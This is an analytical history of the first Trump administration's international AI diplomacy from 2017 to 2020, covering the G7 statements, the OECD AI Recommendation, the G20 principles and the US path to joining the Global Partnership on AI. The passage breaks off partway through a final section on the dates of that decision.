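# The first Trump administration's AI diplomacy: the OECD AI Principles, the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI

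## The forums, the officials and the Franco-Canadian proposal, 2017 to early 2019

Between 2018 and 2020, President Donald Trump's first administration had to decide which international commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) to accept. In May 2019 it endorsed a set of principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy democracies, and in June it endorsed a version of them at the G20, a forum of the largest economies. It was much less receptive to a plan by Canada and France for a new international body on AI. The administration did not join that body, by then renamed the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), until May 2020, and American officials presented the decision as a response to China.

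None of these commitments was legally binding. They differed in who had to agree to them and in how much follow-up a government could expect after signing.

### What each forum can ask of a government

The OECD is based on a treaty and has a permanent staff. In May 2019 it had 36 members, not including China. Its Council, on which all the members sit, can adopt a Decision or a Recommendation. A Decision binds every member that does not abstain. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD treats it as a political commitment and expects those who accept it to "do their best to implement" it. Countries outside the OECD can accept one too, and the OECD calls every country that does so an Adherent. If an Adherent then does nothing, the others can point out that it has gone back on a formal promise.

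The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no treaty or staff. The presidency passes to a different country each year, and that country hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Canada held the presidency in 2018, France in 2019 and the United States in 2020, which explains much of the timing of the events described below. The G20 works in much the same way but includes China and Russia.

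Both groups issue statements by consensus, so each government can veto the common text. The statements are only political promises. Washington has no veto over anything that Ottawa and Paris set up by themselves.

### The White House science office

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates policy among federal agencies, handled most of the American side of this diplomacy. It had no director for nearly two years. The Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, on 2 January 2019, and he took the oath on 11 February, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Droegemeier Officially Sworn In As OSTP Director*. The post formally made him the president's top adviser on AI, according to Nextgov's *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, VA CIO on Final Day* (2019).

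Michael Kratsios was in practice the public face of technology policy. In a questionnaire for the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed his positions from 2017 as Deputy Assistant to the President and Deputy US Chief Technology Officer. Because the posts of Chief Technology Officer and OSTP director were both vacant, he was the office's highest political appointee and its de facto head until Droegemeier arrived. Trump nominated him as Chief Technology Officer in March 2019, and the Senate held his hearing on 17 July and confirmed him in August. FedScoop's *Winter Casey, Lynne Parker named deputy US CTOs* gives the same sequence. Formally, the senators voted on his appointment as OSTP associate director, a post that came with the title of Chief Technology Officer.

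Kratsios was therefore still deputy, and a nominee for Chief Technology Officer, when he spoke at the OECD's ministerial meeting in May 2019. An account that gives him the higher post that spring uses the date of his nomination rather than his appointment. He kept the two titles until 2021, and from 2020 he was also acting Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering.

Lynne Parker, a robotics researcher on loan from the University of Tennessee, became Kratsios's deputy only after his own confirmation. In May 2019 she was still OSTP's Assistant Director of Artificial Intelligence, the title listed in NIST's *Lynne Parker Biography*. Kratsios promoted her together with Winter Casey, who had handled OSTP's international affairs.

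Kratsios wrote in the same questionnaire, which he filled in when Trump nominated him to run OSTP in 2025, that he had led US technology efforts at the G7, G20 and OECD and had "helped shape" the first intergovernmental guidelines on AI. As a nominee, he had reason to present his role favorably, but his list of speeches does place him at two of the meetings, the OECD meeting and a G7 ministerial in September 2017.

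### What Washington had accepted by the summer of 2018

That G7 meeting, in Turin, produced the first AI text of the Trump years. In an annex dated 26 September 2017, the ministers of the G7 (2017) agreed that AI was more than an engineering problem and called for a "human-centric approach" in harmony with their laws, policies and values. They acknowledged the importance of research into AI's economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal aspects, and wanted to explore "multistakeholder" approaches to regulation, which involve companies, academics and civil society as well as governments. The two-page annex proposes little beyond further discussion, with the OECD's support.

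The innovation ministers went further in Montreal on 28 March 2018. Their statement on AI, an annex to the G7's *Chairs’ Summary* (2018), has three themes: growth, trust and inclusion. Much of it would have suited American trade negotiators. The ministers praised "market-led" innovation and backed voluntary, industry-led technical standards. They opposed unjustifiable laws that force companies to keep data inside a country, and general rules that require them to hand over source code as a condition of entering a market.

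But the same ministers described privacy as a fundamental value and wanted mechanisms to hold AI systems accountable. They said they would encourage research on ethics and on bias in datasets, and they endorsed efforts to involve women, ethnic minorities, LGBTQ people and indigenous people in developing AI. The wording is soft throughout. The G7 members only "recognize" and "endorse" points on privacy, accountability and inclusion, and they say only that they "will endeavor" to encourage the research. In Montreal they agreed to further dialogue, convened by the OECD, and to a single conference that Canada would host in the autumn. A temporary working group would help prepare the conference, but the ministers did not agree to create a permanent institution.

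In June the G7 leaders took up AI at their summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. Their *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* contains twelve commitments. Most restate the March text, with more about women and underrepresented groups. The leaders went further on privacy, which they committed to safeguard "including through the development of appropriate legal regimes", where the ministers had written only of enforcing existing laws.

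It is hard to say how far the United States supported the Charlevoix AI text. Trump withdrew his endorsement of the summit's main communiqué shortly after leaving, and it is unclear whether he meant to disown the AI text too. The White House later published a list of international AI documents that includes the ministers' statements of September 2017 and March 2018 but not the Charlevoix text. The two ministerial statements are therefore a fairer basis for judging what came later.

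By that standard, the administration had already agreed that AI should be human-centric and accountable, that its ethics needed study, and that governments should discuss it with people outside government. An official could later object to a new organisation without retreating from these positions, but not to AI ethics or inclusion as subjects for diplomacy. The ministers had not used the phrase "human rights" in either text, whereas Canada and France put it near the centre of theirs.

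### From study group to panel

The idea of a standing body seems to have come from Paris. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the think tank The Future Society, traced it to President Emmanuel Macron's launch of the French AI strategy (Miailhe 2018, in *AI & Global Governance*). Macron presented the strategy on 29 March 2018, the day after the ministers finished their meeting in Montreal.

The official Canadian account starts later, on 7 June, just before the Charlevoix summit. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the two governments reaffirmed the March text and called for an "international study group", which was not in that text. It would include government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society. They would work independently, analyse the scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence on AI, and identify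 the consequences of its use. A "small permanent structure" would support them. A task force, open to other interested parties, would work out the scope and governance by the end of the year and share its results within the G7.

The study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) by 6 December 2018, when Canada held the conference in Montreal that the ministers had ordered. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the panel's mandate there with his innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and the French digital minister, Mounir Mahjoubi. Mahjoubi expected G7 and EU countries to take part, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018). Kratsios spoke at a National Science Foundation event that day, though other American officials may well have been in Montreal.

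The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, is short and rather loose. The panel's mission was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would do this in three ways:

- write reports and assessments at the request of its members
- set up working groups to share information
- follow what the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations were doing on AI, and look for gaps

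The panel's possible themes, offered only as illustrations, included data access, privacy, the future of work, human rights and "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good". The text added almost no detail to the June statement about who would sit on the panel, and it omitted the earlier line about working independently.

The Government of Canada's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft of 16 May, set out the missing institutional structure. An annual high-level meeting would give strategic direction, and a steering committee of states, companies, scientists and civil society would meet two or three times a year. The experts would hold a yearly plenary to produce a report, supported by working groups and an independent secretariat that handled administration. Participating countries would "commit to consider and advance the observations and conclusions of IPAI". This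 promise was weak, but it covered conclusions not yet written, and the G7 ministers had made no similar promise.

Countries would also have to sign up to a list of values. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has ten, beginning with an approach to AI "grounded in human rights". Others cover the UN's 2030 development goals, gender equality, open data and democratic institutions, including the free market. The draft acknowledges that some of these values might conflict and leaves each participant to set priorities. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the EU as having expressed interest by then, but not the United States.

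### How much of a climate panel?

Almost everyone who wrote about the proposal compared it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose scientists assess published climate research for governments. Miailhe and WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* both described the new panel as modelled on it. According to Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of heavy technology regulation, France promoted the idea in Montreal as "an IPCC of AI". But neither the June statement nor the December mandate mentions the IPCC.

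Like the IPCC, the proposed AI panel was meant to bring experts together to give governments a common base of evidence, but the resemblance is limited. The IPCC is open to every UN member, reviews existing research on a regular cycle, and avoids telling governments which policies to choose. The AI panel was perhaps closer to a think tank with governments on its board. It would have started with a small group of like-minded countries, taken requests from its members, and seated companies beside scientists, and its stated purpose was to guide policy.

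Miailhe thought the IPCC was a model worth copying because AI, like the climate, is complex and uncertain, and because governments could measure progress against a shared body of facts. He acknowledged that critics had faulted the IPCC for handling uncertainty imprecisely and for the value judgements in its assessments, and he expected an AI panel to have the same problems.

Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”* that those problems were fatal. Climate scientists can converge on an objective truth, she wrote, but no panel can settle ethical questions about AI or decide how much economic disruption a country should tolerate in exchange for progress. She added that too many bodies were already working on AI ethics and that the G7 would do better to connect its research laboratories.

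Chivot's first objection is only partly fair. The effect of AI on jobs is an empirical question, and a panel could usefully collect evidence on it. But she has a point about "public good", which is not an empirical question. Her complaint about duplication is harder to answer, since the G7 had given the OECD the job of convening this discussion only months before.

In November 2018 Macron told the Internet Governance Forum, a UN gathering, that the world was being offered a "Californian form of Internet" run by private giants and a Chinese one run by the state. He presented regulation as the way between them (Macron 2018, *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*). He was talking about the internet at large, but later in the same speech he took up the plan for an AI panel. An American official who heard both parts might reasonably have wondered which side of the argument over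 regulation the panel would take.

### The American AI Initiative

Trump set out his own approach on 11 February 2019, the day Droegemeier took his oath. The White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019) created the American AI Initiative, a national strategy with five principles. Under these principles, the United States must drive technical breakthroughs, develop technical standards while reducing barriers to testing and deployment, train workers, foster public trust, and promote an international environment that suits American AI.

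The order placed no duty on any private company. Trump gave the director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' budgets and rules, 180 days to issue a memorandum on how agencies should approach AI. The memorandum had to cover "regulatory and non-regulatory approaches" and ways to reduce barriers to the technology's use, and the public could comment on a draft. Trump clearly leaned towards lighter rules, but he did not rule regulation out.

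The order uses the phrase "American values" several times, nearly always beside civil liberties and privacy, but never defines it. Its definition of artificial intelligence, "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", is also unhelpful. If "American values" means mainly civil liberties and privacy, it overlaps heavily with what the G7 ministers had already endorsed and with a fair part of the Franco-Canadian list. The difference would then be who wrote the list and what came with it.

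The order is more definite on foreign policy. Trump wanted an international environment that "opens markets for American AI industries" while keeping critical technology away from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". He favoured joint research with partners and allies, and international standards that reflected federal priorities. The order does not mention China by name, or the OECD, the G7 or the G20. Nothing in it prevented the United States from signing non-binding principles that did not interfere with American companies. A panel with its own secretariat and a brief to guide policy fitted less well with these aims, though the order did not forbid that either.

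## The OECD Recommendation and the G20 principles, May and June 2019

When Trump signed the executive order in February 2019, the OECD had nearly finished its Recommendation on AI, which American officials had been helping to write. The Recommendation suited the administration because it was not binding and left open whether governments should regulate AI. But it also committed the United States, at least on paper, to human rights, labour rights and lower inequality, none of which the executive order mentions.

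### How the OECD wrote the text

In May 2018 the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, on which the member governments sit, decided to form a group of experts to work out which principles might lead people to trust and use AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society, universities and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019 and in Dubai in February, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

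The experts' paper, which also proposed a common definition of an AI system, "informed" the draft, according to the OECD. Government delegates then worked out the Recommendation in the committee, consulted other parts of the OECD and approved a final draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers adopted it in Paris on 22 May. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to an OECD press release (2019).

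### The ten points

The Recommendation defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. That would include a program that ranks job applicants as well as a self-driving car.

The first five points are the values-based principles, which mostly concern "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in building, deploying or operating an AI system. Governments that accept the text agree to promote and implement these principles, and are AI actors themselves whenever they run such a system. The other five points are policy recommendations to governments.

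| Point | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Use AI to benefit people and the planet, reduce inequalities and protect the environment | Which aim comes first when they conflict |
| 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness | Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; provide safeguards such as "capacity for human determination" | Which decisions a person must make |
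| 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; give those it harms enough plain information to challenge the outcome | What counts as "meaningful information", and who would hear the challenge |
| 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Keep systems safe in normal use and foreseeable misuse; keep data and decisions traceable; manage risk at every stage | Which risks are "unreasonable", and who checks |
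| 1.5 Accountability | Answer for the proper functioning of AI systems | To whom, and with what penalty |
| 2.1 Research and development | Consider long-term public investment, including in open datasets and in research on social and ethical questions | Any sum or date |
| 2.2 Digital ecosystem | Foster infrastructure and ways of sharing AI knowledge | Whether anyone must share anything |
| 2.3 Policy environment | Ease the move from research to deployment; consider controlled testing; review existing rules | Whether the review should end in fewer rules or more |
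| 2.4 Skills and labour market | Train people, support displaced workers and seek a fair transition through talks with employers and unions | Who pays |
| 2.5 International co-operation | Work together in the OECD and elsewhere; promote global technical standards; develop comparable measures of AI | Which forums to use |

The OECD Recommendation leaves considerable room for interpretation. Four of its five principles apply only in a way "consistent with the state of art" and make allowance for context. A company could therefore argue that a full explanation of its system's decisions was beyond current technology. Governments need only "consider" spending money, but the wording on workers is firmer, stating that governments "should take steps" to ensure a fair transition.

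Under point 2.5, governments should support open initiatives that cross borders and sectors, include people outside government and build up "long-term expertise on AI". This fairly describes the panel that Canada and France were trying to set up, and the OECD's background note lists the panel among the outside efforts that the committee should take into account. Point 2.5 did not oblige the United States to join anything, but it makes it harder to argue that the OECD principles and the panel were alternatives.

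The Recommendation's follow-up is modest, with no complaints procedure or penalties. The Council told the committee to develop practical guidance and report on it by the end of 2019, provide a forum where governments could compare their experience, and report on implementation within five years and regularly after that.

### Kratsios's case in Paris

Kratsios announced American support for the principles at the OECD Forum on 21 May, the day before ministers adopted them. The White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews* dates his remarks to 22 May, but in them he spoke of unveiling the principles "tomorrow". LittleSis, a website that tracks connections among powerful people, has reposted the full speech. The repost matches the passages quoted by the White House and MIT Technology Review.

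Kratsios spent most of the speech arguing against rushing to regulate AI. He said AI would bring large benefits, many of them as hard to foresee as the later uses of the cellphone. Governments should base policy on facts about AI's effects rather than on fear, he argued, and they could gather those facts only by allowing innovation first. A rush to impose "onerous and duplicative regulations" would "only cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments". The principles therefore mattered as a joint statement by countries that wanted to move ahead. He said "America and like-minded democracies of the world" would commit to common AI principles for the first time in history.

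That description reasonably fit most of the countries signing that week, but it is less accurate about the text, which invites every country that has not yet accepted it to do so and sets no test of elections or civil liberties. The OECD's list of the expert group also includes an official from Russia's economics ministry, a second Russian participant and a manager from a Singapore government agency, all from countries outside the OECD. Two days before the speech, Delcker (2019) reported in *US to endorse new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* that OECD officials hoped the G20 countries, including China, would express support for the principles "in one form or another".

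Kratsios also said that the Recommendation calls for "flexible, light touch policy environments", but the phrase "light touch" does not appear in it. Point 2.3 leans that way, asking governments to review their rules "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". But the preamble notes that existing legal frameworks may need assessment and that governments may need to develop new approaches. Anne Carblanc, who ran the OECD division responsible for the principles, told Delcker that it was "completely premature to know whether and what to regulate". A light touch was one policy that a signatory could follow, and the European Commission, which was less inclined to it, also backed the principles.

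The Recommendation contains no similar warning about authoritarian governments. If anything, its preamble undercuts the warning, because it treats trust as a condition for the spread of AI and trustworthiness as something on which companies might compete. Kratsios gave no example of a rule that had caused a democracy to lose its lead. Hardly anyone would defend "onerous and duplicative" regulation, but people disagree about which rules fit that description.

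On risk, Kratsios warned against "speculating too much on perceived harms that have not come to fruition". Under principle 1.4, developers and operators should manage risks at each stage of a system's life and prepare for foreseeable misuse, which requires some speculation about harms that have not happened yet. The two positions are compatible because Kratsios was talking about regulators, but his speech also leaves out the responsibility of developers and operators to manage risk.

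Kratsios's summary of the values was selective too:

- Both the speech and principle 1.2 include freedom, dignity, privacy and the rule of law.
- Kratsios added respect for intellectual property and "free, fair, and reciprocal markets". The Recommendation mentions intellectual property only in the preamble, as an area of existing law, and does not mention reciprocal markets.
- Kratsios left out equality, non-discrimination, diversity, fairness, social justice and labour rights, all of which are in principle 1.2. The phrase "human rights" does not occur in the speech.

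The G7 ministers' statements of 2017 and 2018 also omitted the phrase "human rights". The United States accepted the phrase in the Recommendation but did not publicize it afterwards.

Finally, Kratsios said that the policies of the American AI Initiative "should sound familiar" to an audience that knew the Recommendation. He was right about the second half of the Recommendation, which, like the initiative, covers research funding, access to data, training for workers and international engagement. The first half matches the executive order only on trust, privacy and civil liberties, and the order contains nothing like the Recommendation's right to information for challenging a decision. The Recommendation has no equivalent of the order's aims of opening markets for American companies and keeping technology from adversaries. The order cannot have shaped much of the experts' work, because they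 had held three of their four meetings before the month Trump signed it.

### Did the United States lead the drafting?

In Paris, Kratsios said only that the United States had "worked closely" with its partners on the draft. Nine months later, he and Parker went further, writing in the opening letter of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *American Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a progress report on the strategy, that the administration had "led the development of the first international statement on AI Principles". The announcement of the report, in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020), uses almost the same words. But the report's chapter on international work says that the United States "joined with other OECD countries", as does a later White House page.

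There is decent evidence that American officials cared about the text. "The U.S. was interested in pursuing this," Carblanc told Delcker, adding that the Americans were "very present on everything digital" at the OECD. Delcker also reported that American officials were alarmed that the EU's new privacy law looked likely to become a global standard, and that they had stepped up their work with the OECD to keep the same thing from happening with AI. That motive is an inference, but a natural one.

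Fiona Alexander, head of international affairs at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, gave a more diplomatic version on the day of adoption. Her agency is the part of the Commerce Department that deals with internet policy. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019) wrote that the OECD's members share democratic values and a commitment to innovation, and that its expertise made it a place where the United States could "continue to promote a pro-innovation agenda". The United States Council for International Business, an American lobby group, said that its members sat in the expert group and "contributed directly" to the principles, which it praised as "not prescriptive" (USCIB, 2019).

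Others claimed credit too. EPIC, an American privacy organisation that had campaigned for such principles, wrote in *OECD Announces AI Principles, 42 Nations Endorse* (2019) that civil society groups had "played a key role". The OECD's own account describes a committee and a group of experts and singles out no country. That is weak evidence against the White House's claim, because international organisations seldom credit one member for a collective text.

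The content of the Recommendation is better evidence of the American role. If the United States had led the drafting in any strong sense, the text would probably be closer to the executive order, and Kratsios would have had less to leave out of his speech. The United States seems to have been an active participant and probably an influential one, particularly in keeping binding rules out of the discussion. The claim that it led is unproven, and the White House did not make it consistently even within one report.

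### The G20 version

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, under Japan's presidency on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD's vote. In their statement (G20, 2019), the ministers committed to a "human-centered approach to AI", guided by G20 AI Principles "drawn from the OECD Recommendation". This was the first time the G20 had agreed on principles for AI, according to the *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

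The ministers attached the principles as an annex, which reproduces all ten of the OECD's points nearly word for word, including the reference to "human rights and democratic values". In it, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, to take note of a text is to acknowledge that it exists without agreeing to it. The ministers described the recommendations as "guidance for consideration by policy makers".

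They also dropped all the text surrounding the ten points. The annex does not define an AI system or an AI actor, although the principles are about both. It does not provide for a committee to monitor what governments do or a report after five years, so a country that accepted the G20 version without becoming an Adherent accepted the principles without any follow-up.

At the Osaka summit at the end of June, the G20 leaders committed to a human-centred approach to AI and, in even weaker language, said that they "welcome the non-binding G20 AI Principles". The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which lists G20 commitments, counted the human-centred approach as a commitment and put the welcome in square brackets.

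The G20 supported the half of the OECD principles about equality, human rights, transparency and accountability, but only took note of the other half. In its progress report of February 2020, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy nevertheless wrote that the principles reflected American priorities such as long-term research, fewer barriers to innovation and a trained workforce, all of which belong to the second half, and that in June 2019 "the G20 also adopted these principles".

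### China's assent

According to the ministers' statement, all G20 members attended the Tsukuba meeting. Since the G20 works by consensus, the governments of China, Russia and Saudi Arabia accepted a text under which those who build and run AI should respect democratic values.

In May, MIT Technology Review observed that the principles seemed to contrast with China's use of AI, especially face recognition and the surveillance of ethnic groups. A month later, China supported the same wording, which makes it harder to describe the principles as the common ground of like-minded democracies. Beijing may have meant it, in which case the principles are not peculiar to democracies. It is much more likely that Beijing judged the wording loose enough to support without changing its practices. If so, the wording also does little to distinguish democracies from other governments.

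Later research gives some support to the second reading. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, analyzed 11 AI rulebooks from seven jurisdictions, including China, and mapped each requirement onto an OECD principle. It found that China and the United States emphasized the principle on human rights and democratic values more than other governments did. This suggests that a single principle can cover a wide range of rules, and the same analysis found that governments impose quite different requirements in the name of the same principle. Global Trade Alert did the mapping itself, so the finding does not mean that Chinese regulators had the OECD in mind.

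Kratsios's claim still holds in part, because China did not become an Adherent. Only Adherents accepted the OECD's monitoring and the expectation that they would implement the Recommendation. The democracies had therefore promised somewhat more than China, though the additional commitments concerned procedure rather than values.

### What a non-binding text is worth

The OECD usually answers by pointing to its 1980 privacy guidelines, which are also not binding but which, it says, underlie many privacy laws in the United States, Europe and Asia. Officials gave Delcker the newer example of the London Metal Exchange, which had announced in April 2019 that by the end of 2022 it would admit only metal that complied with the OECD's guidelines on responsible mineral supply chains. Both texts were voluntary, but legislators gave force to the privacy guidelines and a private exchange did the same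 for the supply chain guidelines.

Jessica Cussins Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought something similar could happen with AI. In *3 reasons you should pay attention to the OECD AI principles*, published in The Hill, she argued that the principles were more comprehensive than most national AI strategies and easier to spread beyond Europe than the EU's ethics guidelines. If even a few powerful countries turned them into policy, she suggested, those countries might have enough influence over multinational companies to set a standard for everyone. The ITUC, the global trade union confederation, called the G20 principles "an important outcome to track".

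The United States' decision not to abstain also suggests that it intended to carry out the Recommendation. OECD members that do not intend to carry one out usually abstain, as the OECD explains in its notes on legal instruments, and the administration was willing to stay out of international initiatives at the time. Fortune (2019) compared the Recommendation with the Christchurch Call, an appeal against online extremism that the White House had declined to support that same month.

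Fortune, however, called the content "mostly fluffy stuff" and an international bureaucrat's version of "motherhood and apple pie", though it still thought joining was better than not joining. A harsher criticism is that vagueness served the companies. McNeil, a doctoral candidate, argues in a set of slides titled *Big Tech, International Organizations, and the Discursive Constitution of Global AI Governance* that large technology firms used bodies like the OECD to promote market-friendly principles and resist binding law. The slides assert this more than they demonstrate it, and the expert group also included trade unions and privacy campaigners. But the suspicion is understandable when a business lobby welcomes a text because it is "not prescriptive".

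The precedents are also less encouraging than they look. The minerals guidelines describe steps that a company can take and an exchange can check. The AI principles contain no such steps, and the Council left the committee to develop practical guidance later. The privacy guidelines mattered most where parliaments turned them into binding law, which Kratsios had urged governments not to rush. The United States accepted those guidelines in 1980, but by 2019 Congress had still not passed a general privacy law covering private companies. Even a sincere endorsement of an OECD text could evidently go decades without legislation.

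## From refusing the panel to joining the partnership, May 2019 to June 2020

On 15 May 2019, a week before the OECD adopted its Recommendation, the G7's digital ministers met in Paris and discussed the Franco-Canadian plan for the IPAI. The United States attended. According to the G7's *Chair's Summary*, France and Canada had received "expressions of interest" from every other G7 member except the United States, and from India and New Zealand. Australia and Chile, which attended as guests, are not on the list either, so a country's absence from it did not necessarily mean hostility to the plan.

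The summary is the French chair's account of the meeting, and it does not give the Americans' reasons. According to the summary, the "sherpas", the officials who prepare summits for their leaders, would continue the talks until the G7 summit at Biarritz in August. The sponsors were more confident. The Government of Canada announced the next day that the formal launch would be at Biarritz, and Cédric O, the French digital minister, said France was working to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7".

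### Biarritz and the new name

At Biarritz on 26 August, the G7 leaders and four guest countries approved the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), but they did not launch the proposed body, by then renamed the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). In the strategy's only sentence on GPAI, the leaders "acknowledge" it as "an initiative proposed by Canada and France", along with "other related initiatives". That wording commits nobody to join. In the next sentence, they welcome the OECD's willingness to support the G7's work on AI.

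In the same paragraph, the United States also made a less obvious concession by accepting the panel's stated purpose nine months before it accepted the panel. Canada had described that purpose in May as supporting and guiding the responsible development of AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth". At Biarritz the leaders acknowledged the need to do this in almost the same words.

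Bertrand Pailhès, France's national coordinator for AI, told a parliamentary hearing that the Biarritz summit had produced an agreement to create an "IPCC of AI", with support from G7 members (Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019)). He may have been referring mainly to an agreement between Canada and the OECD, which he also mentioned. The text that the United States approved contains no agreement to create anything.

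The sponsors went ahead anyway. In September, Canada and Quebec promised C$15 million over five years for a centre in Montreal, two-thirds of it from the federal government (Byrd, 2020, *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report*). In October, Macron announced that a second centre, in Paris, and a secretariat at the OECD would also support the partnership, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

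### Was the United States the only holdout?

An Associated Press (AP) article, republished by Manufacturing Business Technology as *US Joins International AI Panel*, later called the Trump administration the "lone holdout" among G7 leaders. The phrase is fair in that no other G7 government publicly refused, but it could wrongly suggest that the other six were building the partnership together.

In November 2019 the negotiators were still mostly French and Canadian, according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019). Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, said his government was "not yet" taking part because the idea was "not so clear for us at the moment". He said Japan might join if the idea became clearer, but also suggested UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, might be useful because its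 members came from all over the world. Japan had expressed interest in May, and by January 2020 press accounts counted it as a supporter.

It is also unclear how much the Americans took part before joining. Kratsios told Fox News in May 2020 that the decision to join followed "years of negotiation", and the AP reported talks over the previous year. The Americans may have negotiated through the G7 while leaving the drafting to others.

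### The objection and the answer

Kratsios told Fox News that the administration had found the plan "overly focused on regulation" and not focused enough on research, development and commercialisation. Parker, by then his deputy, had objected in January 2020 that the plan looked too bureaucratic and could hinder American technology companies, according to Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* (2020). Bloomberg also reported concern that the group would conflict with the OECD's framework, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Joins Global Partnership on AI to Check China's Power*.

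The partnership could not regulate anyone, but the American position does not depend on its having legal powers. Under the May 2019 draft, participants would still have promised to advance the experts' conclusions. Canada expected the panel to coordinate "AI policy development", and its ten values would have given governments a second list to follow just as the OECD was finishing the first.

Europe was also moving towards binding rules. Pailhès told the same parliamentary hearing that the European strategy was to build trust through regulation, and that the incoming president of the European Commission wanted to start work on an AI law within 100 days of taking office. An American official could reasonably expect a panel based partly in Paris to supply evidence and vocabulary for that law. The law would bind American companies in Europe even if the panel itself had no binding powers. No official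 seems to have publicly made quite this argument against the panel, but it is stronger than the claim that a discussion group would hold back American industry.

Kay Mathiesen, who studies information ethics at Northeastern University, said the latter claim "doesn't hold a lot of water". She thought the United States would do better to join early and argue for its own balance between privacy and innovation. She told the AP in May that American companies might have to follow rules developed by the rest of the G7 even if their government stayed away. This also answers the stronger objection well. If the panel was going to influence European law, an American boycott would not prevent that and would leave the Americans with less say over the result.

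Cédric O answered in January 2020 that Western countries needed "to set up some rules that must be common" if they did not want a Chinese model of AI. TNW repeated the remark in *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020). He meant this to appeal to Washington, but rules were what American officials were worried about.

The complaint about commercialisation was already partly out of date, because the plan reported in November included a working group on "innovation and commercialisation". Parker's complaint about bureaucracy was harder to dismiss, because the sponsors were planning three committees, four working groups, two centres and a secretariat for a body with no powers.

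### What changed in the design

GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) is barely a page long and does not mention the council or the steering committee. Science|Business reported at the launch that both were still planned.

| | Draft of May 2019 | Blueprint of November 2019 | Launch in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Annual high-level meeting | Council including ministers | Council including ministers |
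| Steering committee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert work | Annual plenary and working groups | Annual plenary and four groups: responsible AI, data governance, future of work, innovation and commercialisation | The same, with COVID-19 as an early task |
| Centres | None announced | Montreal and Paris | Montreal and Paris |
| Secretariat | Independent | OECD | OECD |
| Values | Its own list of ten | No list reported | Those in the OECD Recommendation |
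| Policy role | Coordination on "AI policy development" | Monitoring and debating policy implications | Research and applied projects, with "policy leadership" at the OECD |

The partnership's structure barely changed between November 2019 and June 2020. The biggest change, from an independent secretariat to one at the OECD, came while the United States was still refusing to join. France and Canada may have made it partly to win over the United States, and the Biarritz text, which the Americans could have vetoed, already pointed towards the OECD. But there were other good reasons to use an existing secretariat, including cost.

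Members' commitments in the founding statement differ from those in the draft of May 2019. Members support human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI", which avoids having two competing lists. They do not promise to advance the experts' conclusions. The partnership's technical work is to strengthen "the evidence base for policy", while the OECD leads on policy itself.

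Kratsios told the AP that the United States had worked to make clear that the partnership "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body". The founding statement does not contain those words but is consistent with them. The Americans seem to have won, or at least benefited from, a real concession on policy. They got less on standards, because neither the 2018 mandate nor the May 2019 draft had proposed that the panel set any. The mission also stayed almost the same. The partnership still exists to "guide the responsible development and use of AI", grounded in the same five things that Canada listed in May 2019.

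### Three dates

The decision became public on 27 May 2020, when The Wall Street Journal published an article by Kratsios. He wrote that G7 technology ministers would agree to launch the partnership the next day. The article's opening is archived as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020).

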